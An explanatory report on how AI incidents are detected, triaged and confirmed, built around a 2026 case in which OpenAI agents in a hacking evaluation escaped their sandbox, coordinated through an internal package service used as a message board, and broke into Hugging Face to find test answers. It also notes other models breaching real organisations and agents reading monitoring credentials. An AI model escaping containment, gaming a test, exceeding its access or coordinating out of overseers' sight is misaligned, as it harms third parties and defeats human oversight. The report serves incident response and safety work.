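# Triage and confirmation of AI incidents: who can evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities after a failure

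## What does it mean to triage and confirm an AI incident?

When an AI system seems to have done something it should not, triage and confirmation are the work of finding out how urgent the matter is and what actually happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the break-in to autonomous AI agents that had taken many thousands of separate actions, and said it did not know which model powered them. Its own logs could not fully show who was running the agents or had lost control of them, whether the agents could do much more than they had just done, or whether other copies were inside other companies at the same time.

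An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, open web pages and edit files. It chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. The transcript of a run records the inputs, actions and results, along with the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out what to do. Investigators value the chain of thought because it often gives a reason for an action, but that reason can be incomplete or wrong. Developers (the companies that train models) usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no access, or only controlled access, to the developer's own systems and the public internet. Many of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and count how many it completes. They worry most about dangerous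 capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some events may be both, such as when an agent leaves its sandbox, which is outside its limits, and damages nothing but could have caused harm.

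### Five tasks

The work that follows a suspected incident involves five different tasks, though people tend to group them together as "the investigation". Resolving one does not necessarily resolve the others.

| Task | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Has something unusual happened? | An alert, a log entry or a complaint that somebody reads and takes up |
| Triage | Is the signal credible, and how fast must anyone act? | Nothing, at this stage: responders judge on partial evidence and revise |
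| Confirmation | Did the event take place, and did an AI system cause it? | Transcripts, and logs from the affected systems |
| Attribution | Which model was it, and who was running it? | Records from the victim and from the operator that match |
| Capability assessment | What can the model do, beyond what it did this time? | Repeated tests under controlled conditions |

Triage is the first sorting of a report by urgency and credibility, before anyone has established the facts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, treat it as the last stage of detection, when staff separate false alarms from genuine incidents and assign a severity level that sends each alert to the right team. They add that the field has no standard way of classifying incidents, so two companies can sort the same alert differently. Triage can also go wrong when detection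 was good. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on June 27, responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Staff had noticed a real event and found its source, but their judgement of its urgency now looks doubtful. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the July incident (2026) that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, though it did not single out the decision to let the test continue.

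Confirming an AI incident is hard because it requires evidence that an AI system caused it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident warrants an international response. The first is whether AI was a causal factor, judged with a stated level of confidence. The paper applies the sequence to ten cases, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the plot, the accused already knew some toxicology, and the framework discarded the case. That is a reasonable default for an organisation with limited attention, but a lack of proof that AI took part does not prove that it didn't, and people can easily mistake a discarded case for one in which AI was ruled out.

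Another of the ten cases was confirmed but not attributed. An AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, this case was an alert, the middle category, although the agent's operator and underlying model remained unidentified. Attribution usually requires records from two parties. In the July case, the link emerged when OpenAI recovered credentials that its agents had gathered, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in.

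Capability assessment normally has to wait for attribution, since nobody can test a model that nobody has identified. It is needed because even a complete transcript of the incident doesn't establish how capable the model is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. On the philosophical account cited there, a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A single break-in is one performance. It may overstate the agent's skill if the agent was lucky or stumbled on a password that someone left in public view, or understate it if the target was easy and the agent stopped once it had what it wanted.

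### One failure, three possible sources

Once an event is confirmed and attributed, somebody has to explain it. The model may have had a capability that nobody knew about. It may have had a propensity, meaning a readiness to do something it was already known to be able to do. Or a safeguard may have failed. Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers (automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs) and access limits that stop people, or the model itself, from using a capability.

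In an invented case, a firm uses an AI agent to match invoices against payments and gives it access to one accounting folder. One night the logs show that the agent has read salary records on a different server, which also held a missing payment reference.

Perhaps the agent got in by finding a flaw in the server's login software, and no earlier test had shown this model finding flaws of that kind. The firm and the developer have then learned something about what the model can do. In the capability evaluation that follows, testers set up fresh servers with comparable flaws, tell the model to break in, give it good tools, switch off whatever would make it refuse, and count the successes. Using prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation.

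Perhaps, though, the developer had known for months that the model could break into such servers, and was surprised only that it did so unasked, to finish an invoice. Since more break-in tests would add nothing, testers would give the model hundreds of ordinary office tasks in which a forbidden shortcut is available, never mention the shortcut, and count how often the model takes it. They would also vary the deadline and the difficulty, because a model that behaves well on an easy task may not when the permitted route is blocked.

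Alternatively, the developer may have known about the ability and the readiness, and so had fitted a filter to block intrusion commands, while the firm had a rule barring the accounting agent from every other server. Either an engineer had left the rule switched off that night, or the filter did not recognise the command. In this case testers check the barrier by replaying the recorded commands, along with variants, to see what gets through, and they hardly need the model to do it.

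The log entry about the salary records could look the same in all three versions, but the remedies have little in common. A new capability may mean that the developer has to reconsider who should have the model, an unwanted propensity calls for retraining or closer supervision, and a faulty rule might take an afternoon to repair. The wrong test can also reassure people falsely. If the testers leave the safeguards on and the model declines to break in, they learn almost nothing about whether it could have succeeded.

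Real failures combine these sources. According to OpenAI, in July agents attacked outside systems without being asked, to solve their test tasks, while the production filters were intentionally off and the sandbox failed to contain them. The categories also overlap slightly. Refusal training counts as a safeguard, but it works by changing what a model is inclined to do, so a breakdown of refusal is both a safeguard failure and a propensity finding.

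The distinction between capability and propensity is well established in the research literature. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single coding model, covers the two separately and describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that can emerge without anyone teaching them. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models harmful tools and records whether they use them, found that a model's general capability was largely independent of its propensity to misbehave. OpenAI's o3 model had a propensity score of 2.2% under standard conditions and o4-mini scored 7.8%, but models with similarly low scores reached as much as 59.3% under pressure. Those models are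 old, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones. But propensity is probably still a rate that depends on circumstances, so a low score under calm conditions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when stuck on an impossible task.

One incident therefore supports different conclusions about capability and propensity. If an agent did something unaided, it can do it at least some of the time. The incident also shows that the agent's propensity to do it is above zero, but gives almost no idea how far above. If a behaviour turns up once in ten thousand runs, a company that runs a million agent sessions a month should expect about a hundred instances, and a pre-release test of a few hundred runs would most likely miss it. Clean results are also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)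 warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and mentions testing versions without refusal safeguards as one way to narrow the gap.

### What counts as an incident

Someone must first decide that an event deserves attention, and no single definition governs that decision. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, requires actual harm. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that takes submissions from anyone, defines incidents more broadly to include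 "an alleged harm or near harm event", as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harm events and near misses as incidents, but exclude earlier conditions, such as a flaw that has not yet led to any event. They noted in July 2025 that no consensus definition had emerged, and Sidhu and colleagues still found none a year later.

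Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox, reaches the public internet, looks around and stops. The OECD's definition classifies this as a hazard, not an incident. Wei and Heim classify it as a near miss, which they count as an incident. Any definition that includes acting outside authorised limits would also make it an incident, whether or not harm was ever close. The label can determine whether anyone opens a file, keeps the transcripts or tells an outsider. Reporting laws use their own, narrower terms.

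The harm-based definition causes a problem for the study of dangerous capabilities, because whether the escape led to harm depended largely on what the agent happened to find outside. The escape would be equally good evidence of what the agent can do if it had found nothing valuable there. A body that records only harmful events will therefore discard some of its best early evidence about capability and start learning only once damage has occurred. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that security-critical sectors define incidents by clear criteria that include near misses and other precursors. It gives the example of US transport-safety rules that make some malfunctions reportable even when they hurt nobody.

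The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that not every anomaly or near miss should trigger a formal report to government, because a flood of minor reports can bury the serious ones and broad mandates can discourage companies from sharing warnings voluntarily. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to file those reports and so have a stake in the question. Still, the concern about volume is fair, since Sidhu and colleagues describe alert overload as a practical problem already. The Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety and wants companies to share them through voluntary channels. Its objection is to compulsory reports, so a developer could still treat every near miss as an incident internally, and triage and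 confirm it like any other.

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Suppose two hundred copies of an agent all take the same forbidden shortcut. Recording two hundred incidents makes one flaw look like many, but recording only one hides how often the failure occurred, which an investigator needs to know to judge the model's propensity for it.

### Who takes part

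The developer has the model, the records of its own tests and the ability to run the model with safeguards removed. The affected third party is the person or organisation whose systems the agent entered or harmed, and it often has only its own logs. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the Commerce Department), test advanced models. A regulator enforces legal duties; the EU AI Office, for example, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests models or investigates incidents, such as METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that examined the agents' behaviour after the July incident. An independent evaluator with standing access inside a developer is called an embedded evaluator.

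Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the early signs of most kinds of AI incident are visible almost only to developers, who also have the least institutional incentive to report them. A developer may see a model do something alarming and never learn whether it harmed anyone, and the people in a position to see the harm cannot see what caused it.

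## How are AI incidents detected, and by whom?

Hugging Face recognised the July attack on it before OpenAI did, although the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, but it discovered that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Both companies have since published timelines detailed enough to work out how long each step took.

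### Warning signs at OpenAI, May to July

The agents ran in a research environment with little or no internet access. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted internally, and many of them shared a single login. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to this service on 20 April. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, a spreadsheet that depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried to make the package service fetch them, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.

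By 26 May agents were using the package service to reach the internet. That same day, agents in unrelated research found six exposed access tokens (which work like passwords) belonging to Hugging Face users, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Around the same time, roughly two weeks after the first note, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. But in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board, although at least two groups of employees had come across it by then.

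The second group was the staff who responded to the monitoring alert of 27 June and let the hacking test continue. The alert was about a scan of the internal network. Agents in the test had taken administrator control of the package service the day before the alert, but OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July. Heavy traffic from the agents had knocked the service out late on 4 July, and the people investigating found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an intruder.

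The takeover therefore went undiscovered for nine days, and it might have gone undiscovered for longer if the agents had put less load on the service. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes another outage, from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was asked to fix a routine bug and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing 13 hours of disruption. Outages are a fairly dependable way to detect incidents because somebody will nearly always investigate them, but an agent can do a great deal without causing one.

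OpenAI took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through the rebuilt service, which had been online for just under 47 hours. Staff had repaired the flaw they found but had not realized that the agents were cooperating. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the research agents that built it came from a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use.

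### The intrusion and the cut-off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the intrusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and the agents then set up a base on a machine outside both companies. OpenAI's chronology dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the first command that agents ran there to 16:07 the same day. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access.

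The campaign lasted about 108 hours, and the agents were taking data from Hugging Face's systems for up to 58 of them. Hugging Face has not said exactly when it detected the intrusion. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, it said it had done so earlier that week, which suggests Monday 13 July, about two days after the first data left its systems.

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of a language model, which separates real signals from daily noise in its security logs. The company credits the correlation of several signals with exposing the attack. Its later report seems to have been less flattering. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but these were not ranked as urgent enough and nobody combined them while the attack was running. Both accounts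 can be right if the correlation worked, but late. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that succeeded, though nothing suggests that the agents intended this. A human intruder who failed that often would probably attract attention or give up.

The attack's timing probably delayed detection too. About two thirds of the 17,613 actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily counts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, shows the same total. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that weekend alerts had been reaching people too slowly.

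### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. They translated the logged actions into individual commands, compared these with records from Hugging Face's platform, and sorted the result into about 6,280 clusters. The agents' logs also contained answers submitted to the test, which helps explain how the later report could state the motive confidently.

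Investigators also had to decode what the agents sent, because the agents had split up and encrypted much of it. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A company can only replace the passwords and keys it knows it has lost, so if Hugging Face had stopped at the first search, it could have believed the breach was closed while most of the stolen credentials still worked.

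The investigators had 17,600 actions to analyze, too many to realistically read by hand, so they used language models, starting with commercial ones. These blocked much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Its first disclosure did not name the models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. By Hugging Face's estimate, the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems.

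Hugging Face concludes that defenders should choose and test an open model before they need it. This advice suits the company, whose business is hosting open models, though it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. The advice still seems sound, because a company under attack cannot wait for a provider to decide whether it is a legitimate investigator. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work, but the programme only helps organisations that have passed the vetting before an attack starts.

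Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the incident with the help of a language model, and noze pointed out at the time that no outside party had confirmed the account. OpenAI's report provides a partial check, agreeing on the general route and the days but differing on some details. According to noze, Hugging Face has the agents running commands with full control of the outside machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed full control to 11:34. Noze also says that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, whereas OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, before the request was closed and the branch deleted. These differences may come from different definitions, or from records that only one side has, and they do not undermine the main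 finding. However, the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the two reports were independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report.

### Finding out whose agents they were

When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it could describe the attacker's behaviour but could not name its operator. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists this contact under 16 July.) Neither company yet had reason to think it was talking to the other party in the same incident.

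At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym runs and began shutting those down at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside storage account, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials and reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

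OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete. The alert of 19 July came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Without that alert, it is hard to say what would have led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI, since it had OpenAI's network name in its evidence, but that would presumably have taken longer.

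The main delays were these, with times in UTC:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | An OpenAI team notices the board, around 26 May | About 14 days |
| Agents take over the package service, 26 June | OpenAI discovers the takeover, 5 July | 9 days |
| Cyber tests resume, 7 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | About a day at most |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11½ days |
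| First data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Last recovered action, 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |
| Last recovered action, 13 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 1 day |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | 1 day |

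Once OpenAI treated the activity as an intrusion, it needed about a day to connect it to Hugging Face and another to say so publicly. The long delays all came earlier, when the evidence was already in OpenAI's systems but nobody had recognised what it meant. Investigating faster would have saved a day or two, while recognising the evidence sooner could have saved weeks and might have prevented the attack.

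### The other incidents of 2026

Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had each said, in the weeks after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of them ran on 15 systems.

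The table lists these cases alongside the other known ones. If a date is known only to the month, the delay is given as a range. A dash means the delay cannot be determined from the dates in the row.

| Event | Who noticed, or how it came out | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI noticed separate activity on 19 July | About 2 days | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI named itself |
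| OpenAI agents use exposed Hugging Face tokens, 26 May | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access at about that time; OpenAI's later review supplied the details | — | 92 days, in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, in evaluations from April onwards | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | — | At least 3 months for evaluations in April |
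| Meta and Google cases | Tests by Irregular, an outside AI security company | — | — |
| Access to the Australian Medicare portal, June | Came to light in August | 1 to 3 months | 72 to 101 days until the government heard, on 10 September |
| Unsanctioned agent behaviour in UK AISI's own cyber tests, 25 to 28 July | UK AISI described it in an incident report | — | — |
| Activity on a German wiki | Outside researchers, who linked it to OpenAI agents | — | — |

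The Medicare case involved two delays. The access was discovered only after weeks or months, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay, because the second depends on what those who know about the access decide to do and what the law requires of them.

An average delay calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table includes only incidents that somebody detected and made public. It leaves out undiscovered incidents, which have the longest delays. The table probably also overrepresents incidents that involve a lot of activity. Hugging Face noticed thousands of actions over a weekend, but an agent that logged in once with a valid password and read a file would be much easier to miss.

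The cluster of cases after July could mean that models had become markedly more dangerous by the summer, or that an embarrassing public case led other developers to search records they had not searched before. Some of Anthropic's evaluations dated back to April, which fits the second explanation. Both may be true, and counting disclosures is not enough to distinguish them.

### What each channel can and cannot see

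Hugging Face's experience in July showed the detection asymmetry that Gomez and colleagues describe. It could tell from the speed and number of actions that automated agents were at work, but it could not see the model or the test behind them. It also had its own security team and AI tools, which most organisations lack. Detection is hardest for victims when an agent uses a genuine login, because someone reading files with a valid password looks much like the account's owner. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI found these accounts in its own review and said it would notify the services.

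The developer has the transcripts, so it could in principle see an intrusion being planned, but in July it wasn't monitoring them in the right way. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system it uses on released products over some of the incident's transcripts, and reported that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but those runs were already known to be bad. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise across ordinary research, where agents probe software all day as part of their assigned tests. OpenAI now says that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem. That would limit the delay between detecting a problem and alerting a person, which was a real weakness in May and June, but it doesn't help with activity that the monitoring fails to flag.

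Another weakness of monitoring inside a developer is that the agents may be able to access it. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the alarms. Developers also cannot monitor copies of open-weight models that other people run. On 16 July, Hugging Face still considered such a copy one possible explanation.

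Much of what the public knows about the earlier events comes from searching old records. OpenAI's first announcement covered the attack on Hugging Face. A week later, its review had found the four accounts on other services, plus a few more that agents had entered during other evaluations, and the August report traced events back to April. Retrospective searches are good at finding earlier events because investigators know by then what to look for, but they depend on somebody having kept the records. OpenAI had preserved the storage of the compromised package service when it took the service offline on 5 July, before it knew how much the contents would matter. These searches cannot prevent incidents, and they are hard for outsiders to judge because only the developer knows which records it searched. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, in addition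 to the review by METR and Redwood Research.

Evaluators watch models more closely than almost anybody else, but only in the runs they set up. The Meta and Google cases arose in Irregular's tests, and UK AISI's report concerns its own tests, so an outside evaluator may well be the one whose containment failed. The attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic breaches also began in evaluations. So many cases probably come from evaluations because evaluators running cyber tests instruct a model to attack things, often with its safeguards off, and because they keep records that somebody can search afterwards. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the serious gap lies between tests before release and the daily use of agents inside companies, where operators may not fully understand the system and check its work less carefully as they come to trust it. Few of the cases in the table come from that setting.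 That may be because such incidents are rarer there, but it could equally be because fewer people are looking for them.

The press usually discloses incidents more than it detects them, because reporters cannot read a company's logs and have to wait for somebody to talk. Reuters was first to report, on 28 July, that the agents had also been inside an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's report a day earlier had mentioned only an unnamed infrastructure provider. Modal's name came out 19 days after the agents first ran commands there, on 9 July. Early reports can also easily mislead. Forlini describes how Hugging Face amended its own text on 29 July to make clear that Modal's platform had not been compromised, and that the agents had come in through an unprotected application run by one of Modal's customers.

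### Detection from open sources

People with no access to either company could, in theory, have noticed the July attack while it was happening, because the agents stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face's site. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security company reports that its monitoring system identified two of these repositories during the incident. The system listed 544 files and retrieved 510. The uploads ran for eight hours and 36 minutes, from the evening of 11 July into the early hours of 12 July, and included working credentials. Hugging Face cut off the agents more than a day and a half after the first of those uploads.

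This may have been a missed opportunity, but collecting files automatically is much easier than understanding them. The company published its analysis after Hugging Face and OpenAI had explained the attack, and relied on their accounts for the wider story. The files alone also left the motive unclear. Some showed a search for test answers, but according to the article, nothing in the toolkit distinguished the agents from an attacker with far broader aims. An analyst who found the repositories that Saturday night would have had good reason to report a serious break-in, but much weaker grounds for saying that a language model was trying to cheat on a test.

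Bollinger and colleagues published their study of this kind of detection on 23 June, less than three weeks before the attack. Drawing on the literature and 14 interviews with specialists, they list 12 traces visible to outsiders that an AI system outside human control might leave, and rate each for feasibility and value. They considered activity in public repositories highly feasible to monitor but only of medium value, which fits what happened in July fairly well. They rated unexpected connections to outside systems as more valuable, but hard to observe without a regulator's powers. Their interviewees most trusted network traffic to the companies that run AI models, because an agent has to contact its model for every step of reasoning. Monitoring that traffic would probably have revealed nothing in July. OpenAI was running both the models and the test on its own infrastructure, so the traffic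 between them did not need to cross anyone else's network.

The interviewees also recommended looking for a mismatch between ability and goal, such as the skill of a state intelligence service applied to something trivial. The July attack fits this pattern almost perfectly, as the agents used several previously unknown software flaws to look up the answers to a test. But an observer has to know the goal to see the mismatch, and in July the goal became clear only from the agents' logs and from OpenAI. Bollinger and colleagues regard open sources as a complement to other methods, unable to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

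Outsiders may do better with conversations that users publish. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects publicly shared transcripts in which an AI system appears to deceive or disobey its user. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it has documented hundreds of incidents. This method can cover everyday use that evaluators do not see, but it is biased towards exchanges that somebody found strange enough to post. It will also miss incidents that no user sees, such as those involving an agent left running overnight.

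The German wiki case also depends on outside researchers, who can show that the activity looks automated and resembles the known behavior of OpenAI's agents, but cannot see the runs that produced it. In July, two companies had to compare credentials, a network name and a storage account before either could be sure. The link between the wiki and OpenAI should count as unconfirmed until a similar comparison matches the activity to OpenAI's records.

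## What should be done in the first hours, before anything is confirmed?

People usually have to act on a suspected incident before they know what it is. In July, Hugging Face had to stop the attack without knowing who was behind it. Early decisions are based on weak evidence, so responders should prefer steps they can easily reverse and keep the records needed to check later whether they were right.

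A workable procedure has seven steps: log the report, preserve the evidence, judge how credible and serious the report is, contain the problem, notify those at risk, assign an owner, and schedule the next review. With enough staff, several steps can happen at once.

### From the first report to the first review

Whoever notices the problem should write down what they saw, when, on which system and how they know, and send it to one place that the whole organisation uses. They should keep observations, such as "the agent opened a file on another server at 02:14", separate from interpretations, such as "the agent escaped", which may be wrong and which colleagues will tend to repeat. Logging fails when a report stays with the team that made it, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

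*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US early-warning system for AI abilities that could cause serious harm. It says each report should include the developer, the model's identifier, the results of all its dangerous-capability tests, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves might want. This list suits the paper's subject, capabilities found in testing, but an incident log also needs the time of the event and the names of the affected systems.

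The people who run the system should start preserving evidence at once, because many systems overwrite their logs automatically and containment can destroy evidence. Switching off a machine, for example, erases its working memory. They should copy the transcripts and logs and record the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. Without those details, nobody can later repeat the run under controlled conditions. OpenAI preserved evidence well on 5 July, when it kept the storage of the compromised package service. The main danger is that the agents can reach the records, so the copies should go somewhere that no agent's login can open.

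The on-call responder then judges how credible and severe the report is, ideally with somebody who knows the model. Credibility depends largely on whether a second record shows the same thing. Severity at this stage means what could happen in the next few hours if the report is true. An innocent explanation can cut this assessment short, as OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let its test continue shows. Almost any alarming behaviour looks normal in a hacking test, so it would have been more useful to ask whether the agents had stayed within the test's limits.

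Containment falls to whoever operates the system, who needs the authority to act without waiting for a meeting. They should usually take the smallest step that stops further harm, such as pausing the run, cutting its network access or cancelling its credentials, but they can easily do too little. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from "threat neutralization", which removes its cause. He warns that lifting containment before the cause is removed brings back the original problem. He is writing about catastrophes, but OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests on 7 July, before staff knew that the agents were cooperating, is a small example. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

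The operator should also warn anyone whose systems or passwords may be at risk, even if the cause is still unclear, because a victim can replace a stolen password without knowing who stole it. A useful warning can be a short list of which credentials to replace, which network addresses to look for and whom to call.

One named person should be in charge of the incident and have the power to stop the system. That person should not be the head of the project that a pause would delay. In its issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum expects the developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead the response, with support from outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies. That is sensible for the first hours, since nobody else has the necessary access. But the developer also has commercial reasons to settle quickly on a reassuring explanation. It can reasonably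 pause a system on its own authority, because a mistaken pause mostly hurts the developer. There is a good case for having somebody outside the project agree to any restart, since outsiders bear much of the risk if restarting is a mistake.

Finally, the owner sets a time to review the decision and writes down what evidence would change it. An hour is reasonable if the problem could be spreading, and a day may be enough if the run has stopped and the evidence is safe. Without this step, a provisional judgement can become permanent because nobody revisits it. OpenAI's decision of 27 June apparently stood until the outage a week later.

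### What the published designs cover

Several organisations and researchers have published designs for parts of this work. RAND, a US research institute, examined preparedness for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such a case should trigger an emergency response. The table compares it with the three designs already mentioned.

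| Design | Who acts first | What decides urgency | What happens before confirmation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Whoever finds the capability tells the developer and a central coordinator | A standard, not yet written, that sorts reports by the action they need | The developer tightens security while an agency checks the finding | How to make the tests themselves reliable |
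| Frontier Model Forum | The developer's own teams | Thresholds that regulators and industry still have to define | Containment, following a prepared and rehearsed plan | A severity scale |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, under escalation rules they have practised | Shared warning criteria that do not yet exist | Containment measures that are quick and flexible | Where the thresholds should lie |
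| Gruetzemacher | Automatic cut-offs, or officials with authority to escalate | How much infrastructure responders would have to restrict | Isolation of a system or a single data centre | Detection and verification |

All four designs call for settling roles and containment measures before an incident, and the Forum adds that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. This capacity seems scarce. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that it "exists on paper only", and records disagreement over whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive.

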